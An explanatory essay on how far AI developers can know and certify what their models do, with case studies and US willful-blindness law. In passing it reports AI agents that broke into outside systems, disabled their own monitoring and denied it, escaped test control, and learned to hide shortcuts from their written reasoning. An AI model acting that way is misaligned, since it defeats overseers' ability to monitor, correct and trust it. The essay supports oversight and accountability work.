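A targeted search works better than a random sample because a model that reaches the internet normally leaves a trace in the transcript, such as a public web address, and software can check every transcript for such traces with little effort. Anthropic searched this way in September, and the first pass excluded about 98% of the material. Suppose a similar filter had kept 2% of the July runs, about 2,800, including all six affected ones. A careful reviewer would then have found all three incidents, whereas a random sample of the same size would have had an 11% chance of including any affected run.

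A targeted search finds only what its designers thought to look for, in the records they chose to include. The January run appears to have been outside the 141,006. If so, reading every one of them would still have missed it. Random sampling can still check the filter. If a random sample of a few thousand discarded transcripts contains something serious, the filter is discarding too much.

Someone also has to think to search. Anthropic searched because OpenAI had published its own failure, and Axios reported that Meta also disclosed in the following weeks that its models had hacked real systems during testing. One company's disclosure can evidently raise the detection rate at others. The formula for a clean certificate omits this effect because it treats each company separately.

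### The report of disconnected monitoring

Such searches also depend on monitoring having been on. According to one unnamed person cited in the Reuters report carried by CTech, monitoring systems were disconnected in some earlier tests of OpenAI's models. The article did not specify how many cases there were or whether an employee or a model had disconnected the systems, and Reuters could not establish a link to the Hugging Face break-in. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the reporting contained "several inaccuracies" but declined to specify them, so it is unclear whether she was disputing this claim.

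Rozen (2026), in *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents*, reports that 29 members of Congress cited the claim in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 10 August. The members, led by Greg Casar (2026) and Doris Matsui, asked OpenAI to describe each case, to say how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorized limits, and to explain the basis for any assurance that no comparable incident remained undiscovered. A good certification form would include similar questions.

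OpenAI replied on 31 August and pointed to its published reports. Two days later Casar wrote back that no OpenAI document had "described, confirmed, or denied" the disconnected monitoring, and that the company had not supplied the count. Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) reports that Anthropic received a similar letter and did not give its count either. A company with a low count would have had good reason to share it, so the missing counts may mean that the numbers were high, but they could also mean that the companies had never counted.

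The monitoring claim therefore still rests on a single anonymous source. It became somewhat more plausible in October, when OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had weakened its internal monitoring while carrying out tasks and that one had then denied it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). Nothing shows that these were the cases the anonymous source described.

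It is also disputed whether OpenAI's account of the summer is complete. On 9 September Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman about new evidence that the agents' activity had been more extensive than the company had disclosed. Casar had already objected to the limits on the outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. He said the investigators had six days of supervised access and could examine only 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the events of May. Anthropic's later agreement with METR runs for an initial eight weeks and allows access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. A signer who wants to rely on outside investigators needs terms more like those, because investigators can't vouch for months they weren't allowed to examine.

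### A training rule broken by accident

Statements about how a company trains its models can be wrong in the same way. Google and Anthropic both try to avoid rewarding or penalizing what a model writes as it reasons through a task, because the model may learn to hide its reasoning instead of behaving better. An executive at either company could have said in good faith that the company followed this practice.

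In October 2026 Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* described a training run that broke the rule because a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone judging the model by its written reasoning would have thought it was behaving better.

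Anthropic had a similar accident. It found that it had mistakenly trained on the models' written reasoning in a fraction of its training runs, and traced the problem to several misconfigurations. In April it froze changes to its main training environments for about a month and rebuilt the system. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of those environments for various faults. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings as false alarms, so a faulty environment could stay in use after software had correctly identified it.

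Mistakes like these make a statement about training false, and they can also hide later incidents. Monitors often look for misconduct in a model's written reasoning, though OpenAI officials acknowledged to Reuters that there are open questions about how well this works. If training has taught a model to leave things out of that reasoning, the company will find fewer incidents when it later searches for them, and the officer who certifies the result will be unable to see why. Certifying a check would be safer than certifying a policy. For instance, the officer could certify that engineers confirmed before each run that no reward or penalty applied to the written reasoning.

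### What a developer can see of its customers

The models discussed so far were running in tests and training that the developer had set up or commissioned. Once customers have a model, how much the developer can find out depends mostly on how it was delivered.

A developer can best see how its models are used when customers go through its own website or programming interface. Each request passes through the developer's servers, so the company can record the account, the prompt and the answer, and can run automated checks on all of them. Representatives Foushee and Thompson give an example in a letter about AI and gun violence. OpenAI's automated review system flagged messages between ChatGPT and a user in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, that discussed gun violence, and the company declined to share them with the police. The company's systems had detected the messages, so any failure was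 in how it responded.

Even here, the developer can see the text but has to guess its purpose. A request to translate a batch of phone calls looks much the same whether it comes from a newspaper or an intelligence service.

Many businesses buy access through a cloud company instead. According to Amazon's documentation for Bedrock, its service for using models from several developers, those developers cannot see customers' prompts or the models' answers. Amazon has the account records and runs its own checks for abuse. A developer's officer could certify what the contract forbids, but would need information from Amazon to say whether customers obey it.

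Under a no-retention contract, the developer processes the customer's requests but keeps no copy afterwards. Automated checks can still block a request as it arrives, but the developer can't review it later. In August, Anthropic was able to find an incident from January only because it still had the transcripts. Some customers need these contracts for good reasons, such as medical or legal confidentiality, so banning them would do harm. But an officer who certifies that customers did nothing prohibited should have to disclose how much of the company's traffic was never stored.

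With open weights, anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines. The developer can count downloads from its own page, but even a diligent signer can't see copies, modified versions or anything that users do with them.

Classified networks are the hardest case for an outsider, and Anthropic has described its position there under oath. Early in 2026 the Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to drop its limits on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued in March, and the government's lawyers argued that the company might disable or alter Claude during a military operation.

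Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, stated in a sworn declaration that once Claude is running on a closed government system, Anthropic can't log in, switch the model off remotely or install an update without the government's approval and action. He added that the company can't see what military users type. Sarah Heck, its head of policy, declared that the Pentagon never raised the fear that Anthropic might interfere with Claude in this way during their negotiations.

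Ramasamy's declaration is a fairly strong attestation. It came from the executive responsible for the relevant business, who risked prosecution for lying. It described what the company could do, which an engineer can determine from how the system is built. The Pentagon could also check much of the declaration, since the government controls the installation. But showing that Anthropic had little control helped the company's case.

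The same facts would be awkward for Anthropic if a senator asked whether the military had respected the two limits at the center of the dispute, because no executive could answer from the company's own records of those systems. Microsoft cited a similar lack of visibility when asked about the Israeli military's use of its products. A developer in this position can report the terms of its contract and what the customer has told it, and should make clear that it is reporting nothing more.

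A developer can know which model it delivered to a government customer. One of Anthropic's risk reports, for example, contains a separate alignment assessment of Claude Gov, the company's version for government customers. An officer could certify which version the company delivered and how the company had tested it. Any statement about later use would have to come from the government or the contractor running the network, since they hold whatever logs exist.

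## How have AI developers' statements held up when someone checked?

Between May 2024 and August 2026, AI companies and their executives made five prominent statements that all looked worse after outsiders compared them with other evidence. Nobody has proved that any of them was a lie. Some were worded narrowly enough to be defensible but left readers with the wrong idea, and others came from people who apparently didn't have the relevant facts. Only one came from an executive speaking for himself, and the other four were company statements with no named signer.

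Checking these statements required very different amounts of access. Anyone with a free account could test the chatbot Grok, while the evaluators who examined Anthropic's claim about its research worked at the company for eleven weeks.

### Grok and images of real people

In early January 2026, users of the social network X were asking Grok, the chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs, including children. On 14 January X's safety team announced "technological measures" to stop the Grok account from editing images of real people in revealing clothing. The German broadcaster DW reported that the restriction covered all users, including paying subscribers. X also said it would block users from generating such images where they are illegal.

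Journalists could check this in minutes. Techyes' *X grok ai policy update deepfake bikini poses* reproduces an article from The Verge, whose reporters found the same evening that the Grok app would still put a person in a bikini. Matthews (2026) reported that The Verge's reporters could still do this the next day. He also quoted Paul Bouchaud of the nonprofit AI Forensics, who could generate photorealistic nudity on the standalone site, Grok.com, that Grok on X would not produce.

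Much of the gap came from the wording. "The Grok account" is the account users tag in public posts on X, but people could also reach the same image generator through an app and a separate website, which X's post didn't mention. In February Reuters reported that the public account was producing far fewer sexualized images than before, while the chatbot itself was still making them. Its reporters had submitted photographs of themselves and colleagues, and Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 at the end of the month, in some cases after being told that the person did not consent. X could therefore defend its statement about the account, but anyone who took it to mean that Grok no longer undressed people was wrong. Engadget later judged, in *You can (sort of) block Grok from editing your uploaded photos*, that the January limits had "only partial success at best".

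Musk blamed user requests and "adversarial hacking" of Grok's prompts. He also wrote on 14 January that he was not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok, then added "Literally zero," without limiting that claim to what he knew. A week earlier, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child abuse images, had said its analysts found sexualized images of girls aged 11 to 13 that users said they had made with Grok. Musk may not have seen that announcement, but it was in the news, and he had good reason to check before making a flat denial.

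### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

In May 2026, OpenAI published the frontier AI framework that California's SB 53 requires. The framework covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. It also defines risk tiers from one to three.

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, looked for those tiers in the system cards of three later releases: the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. It found none, and accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that the cards also had no sections corresponding to the four categories. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it complied. It said its older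 Preparedness Framework, which it had used to rate the models, remained the foundation of its approach, and that the new document explained how its practices fit particular regulations.

OpenAI promised less than the news coverage suggested, which weakens the accusation. It did not explicitly promise to publish a tier for each model. It committed to estimating risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and to publishing details of its assessments in system cards "or in other reporting". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has tier tables for only three of the four categories and calls the company's approach to harmful manipulation "exploratory".

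OpenAI was firmer in another passage, writing that in deciding whether to accept the remaining risk from a model, "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". An investigator would want to know whether anyone at OpenAI had assigned tiers to the three models. If someone had, the dispute is only about publication, but otherwise OpenAI would have to explain why it was impracticable to rate the most capable model it had ever broadly released. SB 53 also requires a summary of catastrophic-risk assessments with each new model, whatever the developer promises in its framework.

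The missing tiers matter less for cybersecurity than for loss of control. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity under the older framework, because with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That is very close to the new framework's definition of tier 3, so readers can infer the missing tier. They can't do the same for loss of control because, according to the Midas Project, the older framework doesn't assess it. A model in the lowest tier for that risk deceives people only in narrow, heavily prompted situations, while one in the middle tier can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI's models had broken into another company in July, so customers and regulators had an obvious reason to want to know which description fit Astra.

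OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in February, when the Midas Project said the company had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards applied only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had given this interpretation in the safety report released with the model. The interpretation may be reasonable, but a promise does little to constrain a company that can decide what it means when releasing a model.

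California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight when it was missing or ignoring signs that its agents had escaped. Bonta enforces SB 53, but the cover of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws instead. The unfair competition law may be easier to use than SB 53, which has a good-faith exemption, because it doesn't require proof that the company knew it was misleading anyone.

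Bonta also writes in the complaint that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The members of Congress who asked a similar question in August got no count, so Bonta's subpoenas seem to have achieved more than their letter. But he accuses OpenAI of withholding details of the incidents and of answering his subpoenas largely with public material and redacted messages.

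Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, reports that OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations. The dispute over tiers is so far about wording, whereas Bonta alleges something closer to falsehood, saying that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and its test environment was flawed.

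### What Microsoft's first review missed

On 15 May 2025 Microsoft published a blog post about its work for the Israeli military. Microsoft (2025) said it had interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and hired an outside firm, and had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used its cloud or AI technology to target or harm people in Gaza. It said it had also found no evidence that Israel's defense ministry had broken its terms of service. Biesecker, Burke and Mednick (2025) noted that the post was unsigned.

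Microsoft said it could not see software that customers run on their own machines or the ministry's government cloud, which other companies supplied, and that its reviews covered neither. This was more candid than a flat denial, but a reader could reasonably infer that Microsoft did know what the ministry was doing on Azure, Microsoft's own cloud.

On 6 August The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls collected through mass surveillance of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's terms prohibit that use, and the company had not listed Azure among its blind spots. Nine days later it announced a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the review had found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's reporting. Microsoft had cut off some cloud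 storage and AI services to a unit of the defense ministry, which The Guardian identified as Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence agency.

The second review succeeded without access to the recordings. Smith said Microsoft had not looked at the ministry's stored content, because it promises customers privacy. Its reviewers worked from the company's business records and found evidence including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft presumably held many of the same records in May. By August it also had a specific allegation to check them against, and Smith acknowledged that The Guardian's sources had information Microsoft could not obtain itself.

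The gap therefore seems to be due to ignorance, which a better search might have corrected. Some employees may also have known more than they told the first reviewers. The Guardian reported that senior executives were worried about this with some staff in Israel. If so, people inside the company knew the fact, but it never reached those who drafted the statement.

Smith's announcement undercut Microsoft's claim that the ministry appeared to be following the terms of service. Microsoft's other claim has held up better, because Smith did not say that the military had used the company's technology to harm people. The Guardian's sources said that officers had used the intercepted calls to help plan air strikes, but Microsoft has not confirmed this.

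The statement "We found no evidence" is much like a knowledge qualifier, because its value depends on the search behind it. Microsoft described its search better than most companies do, but it did not say in May that its reviewers could not read what the ministry kept on Azure. Readers who knew that would have given the result less weight.

### Altman and the equity clause

The Microsoft case concerned what a large company knew, while an older dispute at OpenAI was about one executive's knowledge of documents he had signed.

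OpenAI pays its employees partly in equity, which vests (becomes theirs) over several years. On 17 May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that people leaving OpenAI risked losing vested equity unless they signed a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. Sam Altman, the chief executive, answered on X the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He admitted that its exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

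Four days later Piper published a second article based on documents from former employees, including the incorporation papers of the holding company that manages OpenAI's staff equity. Several passages in those papers gave the company almost unlimited power to take back former employees' equity or stop them from selling it. The papers were dated 10 April 2023 and had Altman's signature on them. Other executives had signed letters telling departing staff that they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested equity.

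Piper asked how the clauses could have got into the incorporation papers without Altman's knowledge, and OpenAI did not answer directly. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said that the team had noticed the problem about a month earlier and that he was responsible for how long it had lasted. That week OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and it released most of them from their promise not to criticize the company.

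The documents show that Altman had an opportunity to know about the clauses, but not that he did know. Chief executives often sign long, lawyer-drafted documents without reading every clause. "This" in his sentence could also mean either that the clauses existed or that staff were using them to pressure departing employees, which he might have missed even if he had read the documents. Nothing Piper published contradicted his claim that OpenAI had never taken anyone's equity.

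If Altman's account is true, his signature in April 2023 was not evidence that he knew what he was signing. That would be a problem for any certification rule, because such rules rely on signers having read the document and checked the facts in it. If the account is false, he lied, and outsiders could test what he said only because former employees had kept the paperwork and were willing to leak it.

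### How fast AI is speeding up Anthropic

The last of the five statements was about a quantity that Anthropic itself found hard to measure. The company's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI, which Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. For the threshold to be met, Anthropic must "observe or expect" capabilities to improve at twice their fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that automation explains the speed-up, rather than more computing power or other inputs.

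Anthropic published a risk report on 14 August 2026, covering the period to 15 July. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI.

Anthropic stated publicly that AI had sped up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, a nonprofit evaluator, read a fuller, private version of the statement. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative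 than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had criticized the same section of the February report for not adequately supporting its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

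The August gap came from Anthropic's wording, which gave the company's best estimate but left out most of the uncertainty. That omission matters a great deal when the estimate is close to a threshold. For example, METR later estimated that scores on Anthropic's index of model capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Treating that interval as a rough probability distribution gives a chance of close to 40% that the true figure is above 2. A company with such an estimate could write "not yet by a factor of 2" and probably be right, but a regulator deciding whether to act would also need to know that there was a roughly 40% chance it was wrong.

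That figure comes from a much deeper check. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time evaluators inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The evaluators interviewed staff about fifteen times and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

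The result is uncertain. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, and a calculation that included other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. It is hard to call the August sentence false, since the true figure could still be below two.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, since publishing methods that speed up AI research could be harmful, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead. Readers can't see the redacted evidence, so they have to trust METR's account of it when judging Anthropic's statements.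 METR had at least secured the right to disclose that material was redacted and to say whether its findings depended on that material.

The terms had been more restrictive for a review of another section, published on 20 October. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions. But a veto makes published reviews hard to interpret as a group, because readers might never hear of a review that a company blocked.

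In the first week of November, Anthropic told investors in its registration statement that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR published its assessment on 5 November. Cotra, a METR employee who had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version, concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In its amended registration statement of 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and not on what it had observed from current ones.

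With that distinction, the August and November statements can both be true. But expectations also count under the policy, so whether Anthropic had met the threshold in August depends partly on what its leaders expected then. METR can measure past progress, but it can check an expectation only if the company wrote it down and shares the record. This gives Anthropic a lot of freedom over when to declare the threshold met.

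The kind of document may partly explain the change, since signing a registration statement carries a liability to investors that working on a voluntary risk report does not. But METR's findings and almost four more months of data could explain it equally well.

### How often are such statements wrong?

These five cases show that a company can mislead people without anyone telling a provable lie. A rule that punishes only lies would have missed most of what went wrong in them. The cases are almost no help in estimating how often AI developers' statements are wrong, because all five became well known for having a problem.

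The groups that check developers' statements also concentrate on failures. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a public dashboard where the group records changes to and violations of company safety policies. The group has complained about OpenAI, and Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* reports that it made a similar complaint about Grok's developer, now called SpaceXAI. But a release that followed its developer's policy would give the group no violation to record.

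Statements that hold up are easy to overlook. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's case that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to sabotage its work. METR saw the unredacted report and found the evidence "generally clearly represented", though it thought more analysis would help in some places. Nobody has counted how many statements developers have made, so five failures could be a terrible record or a very good one.

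The record is also biased in the other direction, because nobody can count the errors that remain hidden. Outsiders could test Grok and read OpenAI's system cards, and they learned about Microsoft and Altman's signature from sources and leaked papers. Anthropic invited METR in. Many safety practices leave outsiders no such evidence. For example, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to stop Claude from helping to make biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. The public found out because Anthropic disclosed it in the August risk report. Statements about internal practices could therefore be wrong more often than statements about products, without the public record showing it.

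Checking a random sample of statements would show roughly how often they are wrong. If a regulator picked 59 statements at random, checked each one thoroughly and found no errors, it could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all such statements were wrong. The checkers would need access to the facts behind every statement in the sample, including facts internal to the company. They would also have to decide what counts as an error. X's sentence about the Grok account and Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" might both be literally true, but both would probably count as errors if the test were whether an ordinary reader would be misled.

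## When does the law treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge?

Under the doctrine of willful blindness, US courts treat a person as knowing a fact if that person believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. The doctrine could apply to an executive who puts off a meeting because he expects to hear about an incident there, then signs a certificate that discloses no incidents. It doesn't cover an executive who never suspected anything, which is probably the more common problem at a company that detects few of its own incidents.

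### A car with a secret compartment

Charles Jewell drove into the United States with 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment between the trunk and the back seat. He testified that he hadn't known the marijuana was there. Some evidence suggested that he was lying, while other evidence suggested that he knew about the compartment, had good reason to think it held marijuana, and avoided looking so that he could deny responsibility later. The charges required knowledge, but the trial judge told the jury that it could convict if Jewell was ignorant "solely and entirely" because he had deliberately avoided learning the truth.

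Judge Browning (1976), in *U.S. v. Jewell*, approved that approach for a divided Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He argued that deliberate ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge, and that people ordinarily say they "know" things they are less than certain of. The difference between these arguments matters because a court that punishes deliberate ignorance under a law against "knowing" conduct is stretching the law if such ignorance is merely as bad as knowledge, but only applying the law if it is a kind of knowledge.

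Browning based the second argument on the Model Penal Code, under which a person knows a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it exists, unless they actually believe that it doesn't. This definition doesn't require the person to avoid the truth, so an executive who thinks an incident very likely and does nothing would count as knowing about it. The instruction in Jewell's trial, by contrast, required a purpose to avoid the truth but didn't mention probability.

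Later courts required both awareness of a high probability that the fact was true and deliberate avoidance of the truth. The Ninth Circuit's current model jury instruction, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, includes both requirements. It also protects defendants who actually believed the fact was untrue, or who were "simply negligent, careless, or foolish".

### The copied fryer

The Supreme Court set out the present test in a patent dispute over a deep fryer. SEB, a French manufacturer, invented a fryer whose outside stays cool, obtained a US patent in 1991 and sold the fryer in America. In 1997 the American company Sunbeam asked Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer owned by Global-Tech, to supply it with fryers. Pentalpha bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong and copied everything except its cosmetic features. That fryer had no US patent marking because SEB had made it for sale outside the United States.

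Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether it could legally sell its fryer, but did not tell him that it had copied SEB's. He failed to find SEB's patent, and in August 1997 he wrote that the fryer infringed none of the patents he had found. Pentalpha started selling the fryer to Sunbeam that month. SEB sued Sunbeam the following March. Pentalpha heard about the lawsuit in April and went on to supply two more American retailers.

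SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing the other companies to infringe its patent. In *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S. A.* (2011), the Supreme Court held that a company is liable for inducement only if it knows that the acts it encourages infringe a patent. SEB had no direct evidence that Pentalpha knew of the patent before April 1998. A lower court nonetheless found that Pentalpha "deliberately disregarded a known risk" that SEB had a patent, and called this a form of actual knowledge.

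The justices thought that standard was too loose. It covered people who knew of only a small risk, and almost anyone who sells a new appliance knows there is some risk that it infringes a patent. It also covered people who were indifferent to a risk but did nothing to avoid learning the truth. To keep the doctrine narrower than recklessness, the Court required proof that the defendant believed there was a high probability that the fact existed and took deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.

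Pentalpha still lost, by eight votes to one. Its chief executive, John Sham, had testified that the company gathered as much market information as it could, so he knew that SEB's fryer was selling well. He was a named inventor on many US patents and knew that products made for other countries usually don't carry US patent markings. The justices found it most telling that Sham hadn't told the lawyer about SEB's design, and could think of no motive for this except to manufacture "a claim of plausible deniability". Asked at trial whether the lawyer would have done better had he known about the design, Sham answered only that patent searches are not easy.

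Pentalpha's lawyer gave an honest but wrong opinion because his client had not told him the most important fact. An AI developer could get a clean report from an outside auditor in the same way, by giving the auditor access to everything except the system that worried the developer's staff.

In *Global-Tech*, the Court did not settle whether refusing to ask counts as a "deliberate action". It said that the federal appeals courts broadly agreed on the test, but some of the versions it quoted are looser. One court had accepted strong suspicion combined with "active indifference to the truth", and another had accepted an intentional failure to investigate. In *United States v. Lewis*, the Second Circuit, which covers New York, held that *Global-Tech* "did not unsettle circuit law". An executive who suspects an incident and does nothing may therefore be willfully blind in one part of the country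 and merely reckless in another.

### Kennedy's dissent

The oldest Supreme Court case that the majority cited in support of willful blindness concerned a false certification by a company officer. The 1899 case involved a law against willfully certifying a check when the customer's account held too little money. The Court said that a bank officer broke this law if he "purposely keeps himself in ignorance" of whether the money was there.

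Justice Anthony Kennedy, the lone dissenter in Global-Tech, read the 1899 case more narrowly. He thought it allowed a jury to infer bad intent from deliberate ignorance, but did not allow ignorance to substitute for knowledge when a statute requires knowledge. He had made the same objection in Jewell's case 35 years earlier, as a judge on the Ninth Circuit.

Kennedy mainly argued that willful blindness is not knowledge. Someone may think it highly probable that a product infringes a patent and still conclude that it doesn't, and it would be odd to say that this person knows it infringes. He thought lawmakers, not judges, should decide whether to punish people who are willfully blind. He also considered the doctrine unnecessary in most cases, because jurors can already treat an effort to avoid evidence as a sign that the person knew what it would show. He objected that the Court, in a civil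 patent case, seemed to be endorsing the rule for every federal crime that requires knowledge, without hearing from criminal defense lawyers.

His objection is weaker against a new certification rule than against an old criminal statute. A legislature that wants to penalize deliberate ignorance can say so in the rule, so judges don't have to stretch the rule's wording to cover it.

### What the WorldCom and Enron juries heard

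Bernard Ebbers was chief executive of the telecommunications company WorldCom, which disguised its decline by recording hundreds of millions of dollars of operating costs as capital spending. A jury convicted him in 2005 and the judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Ebbers had testified that he never believed anything in the company's filings was untrue. His finance chief, Scott Sullivan, testified that he had told Ebbers the accounting "wasn't right".

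The trial judge told the jury it could convict Ebbers on a theory of "conscious avoidance", the New York federal courts' term for willful blindness. The Second Circuit upheld that instruction in *United States v. Ebbers* (2006), largely because of Ebbers's own testimony. He said he had a procedure for signing documents, including WorldCom's annual reports, without reading them in full, and that he threw the management budget report in the trash without reading it. The judges thought a rational juror could conclude that he was trying not to learn that the accounts were wrong.

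Signing an unread document isn't willful blindness in itself. An executive who does so because she trusts her staff may be careless, but she doesn't meet the first part of the test. Ebbers had also attended meetings about the costs at issue and read revenue reports, so the jury had evidence that he at least strongly suspected a problem. Even so, the jurors may simply have believed Sullivan, since the verdict doesn't show which theory they accepted.

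Jeffrey Skilling, the former chief executive of the energy company Enron, objected to a similar instruction for a different reason. The judge told his jury that it could infer knowledge if Skilling "deliberately closed his eyes to what would otherwise have been obvious to him". Carelessness alone was not enough. Skilling argued on appeal that the instruction had nothing to do with his defense, because he had never claimed ignorance. He said he knew what Enron was doing and that it wasn't fraud.

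The Fifth Circuit's *USA v. Jeffrey Skilling* (2009) leaves open whether the judge should have given the deliberate ignorance instruction. The court reasoned that any mistake was harmless because jurors could hardly decide that Skilling should have known about acts he admitted knowing about. The Supreme Court later found a flaw in a different instruction, but the appeals court affirmed the convictions again (Justice Department, 2011).

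The Fifth Circuit also warned that jurors who hear that a defendant can be guilty without actual knowledge may convict him because he should have known, which is negligence. The court therefore wants judges to give the deliberate ignorance instruction only in rare cases, where the evidence suggests an attitude of "Don't tell me, I don't want to know." Such evidence is hard to find in a large company, where an executive can often stay ignorant without saying anything like that.

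Prosecutors have also applied the doctrine to statements made to a safety regulator, a situation closer to an AI developer's. David Geisen was an engineering manager at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The plant's operator had to tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission about its reactor inspections, and a jury convicted Geisen of making false statements. In *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, Katyal, Moreno and Smeltzer (2010) defended the jury instruction on deliberate ignorance by citing evidence that Geisen knew there was a high probability that the information he submitted was false or concealed important facts. Such knowledge may be easier to prove for a manager who works near the equipment than for a chief executive several levels higher.

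### A lower bar in the False Claims Act

Much of this argument does not arise under the False Claims Act, because the Act defines "knowingly" to include deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard. The leading case on what those terms mean concerns prescription drug prices.

In 2006 Walmart began selling a month's supply of many drugs for $4, and the pharmacy chains SuperValu and Safeway responded with discounts. Government health programs often pay no more than a pharmacy's "usual and customary" price to the public. Whistleblowers accused both chains of reporting their higher retail prices instead of the discounted ones. According to the whistleblowers' evidence, Safeway charged $10 in 94% of its cash sales of a 90-day supply of one cholesterol drug but reported prices as high as $108. SuperValu executives called their discount program a "stealthy approach" in emails.

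In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc.* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously held that whether a defendant knew its claim was false depends on what it believed when it submitted the claim. A company that thinks its statement is false therefore can't rely on an innocent reading that its lawyers come up with later. The lower courts had excused the companies in the case, whatever they actually believed, because the phrase "usual and customary" is vague and someone could reasonably have taken it to mean the retail price.

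This would matter a great deal for attestations about AI, which are full of terms with several possible meanings, such as "deployed" and "incident". Under a rule like this one, staff emails about how the company understood a term could decide the case.

The opinion also shows that the False Claims Act requires much less suspicion than Global-Tech does. Under the Act, a company is deliberately ignorant if it is aware of a substantial risk that its statement is false and intentionally avoids checking. It is reckless if it is conscious of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that the statement is false and submits the claim anyway, even if it did nothing to avoid learning the truth. Deliberate indifference to a known risk, which was not enough in Global-Tech, would often be enough under the Act.

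The company must still have been aware of a risk. The Court left open whether the Act also covers a risk so obvious that the defendant should have seen it. If it does, some people who never considered the risk could be punished.

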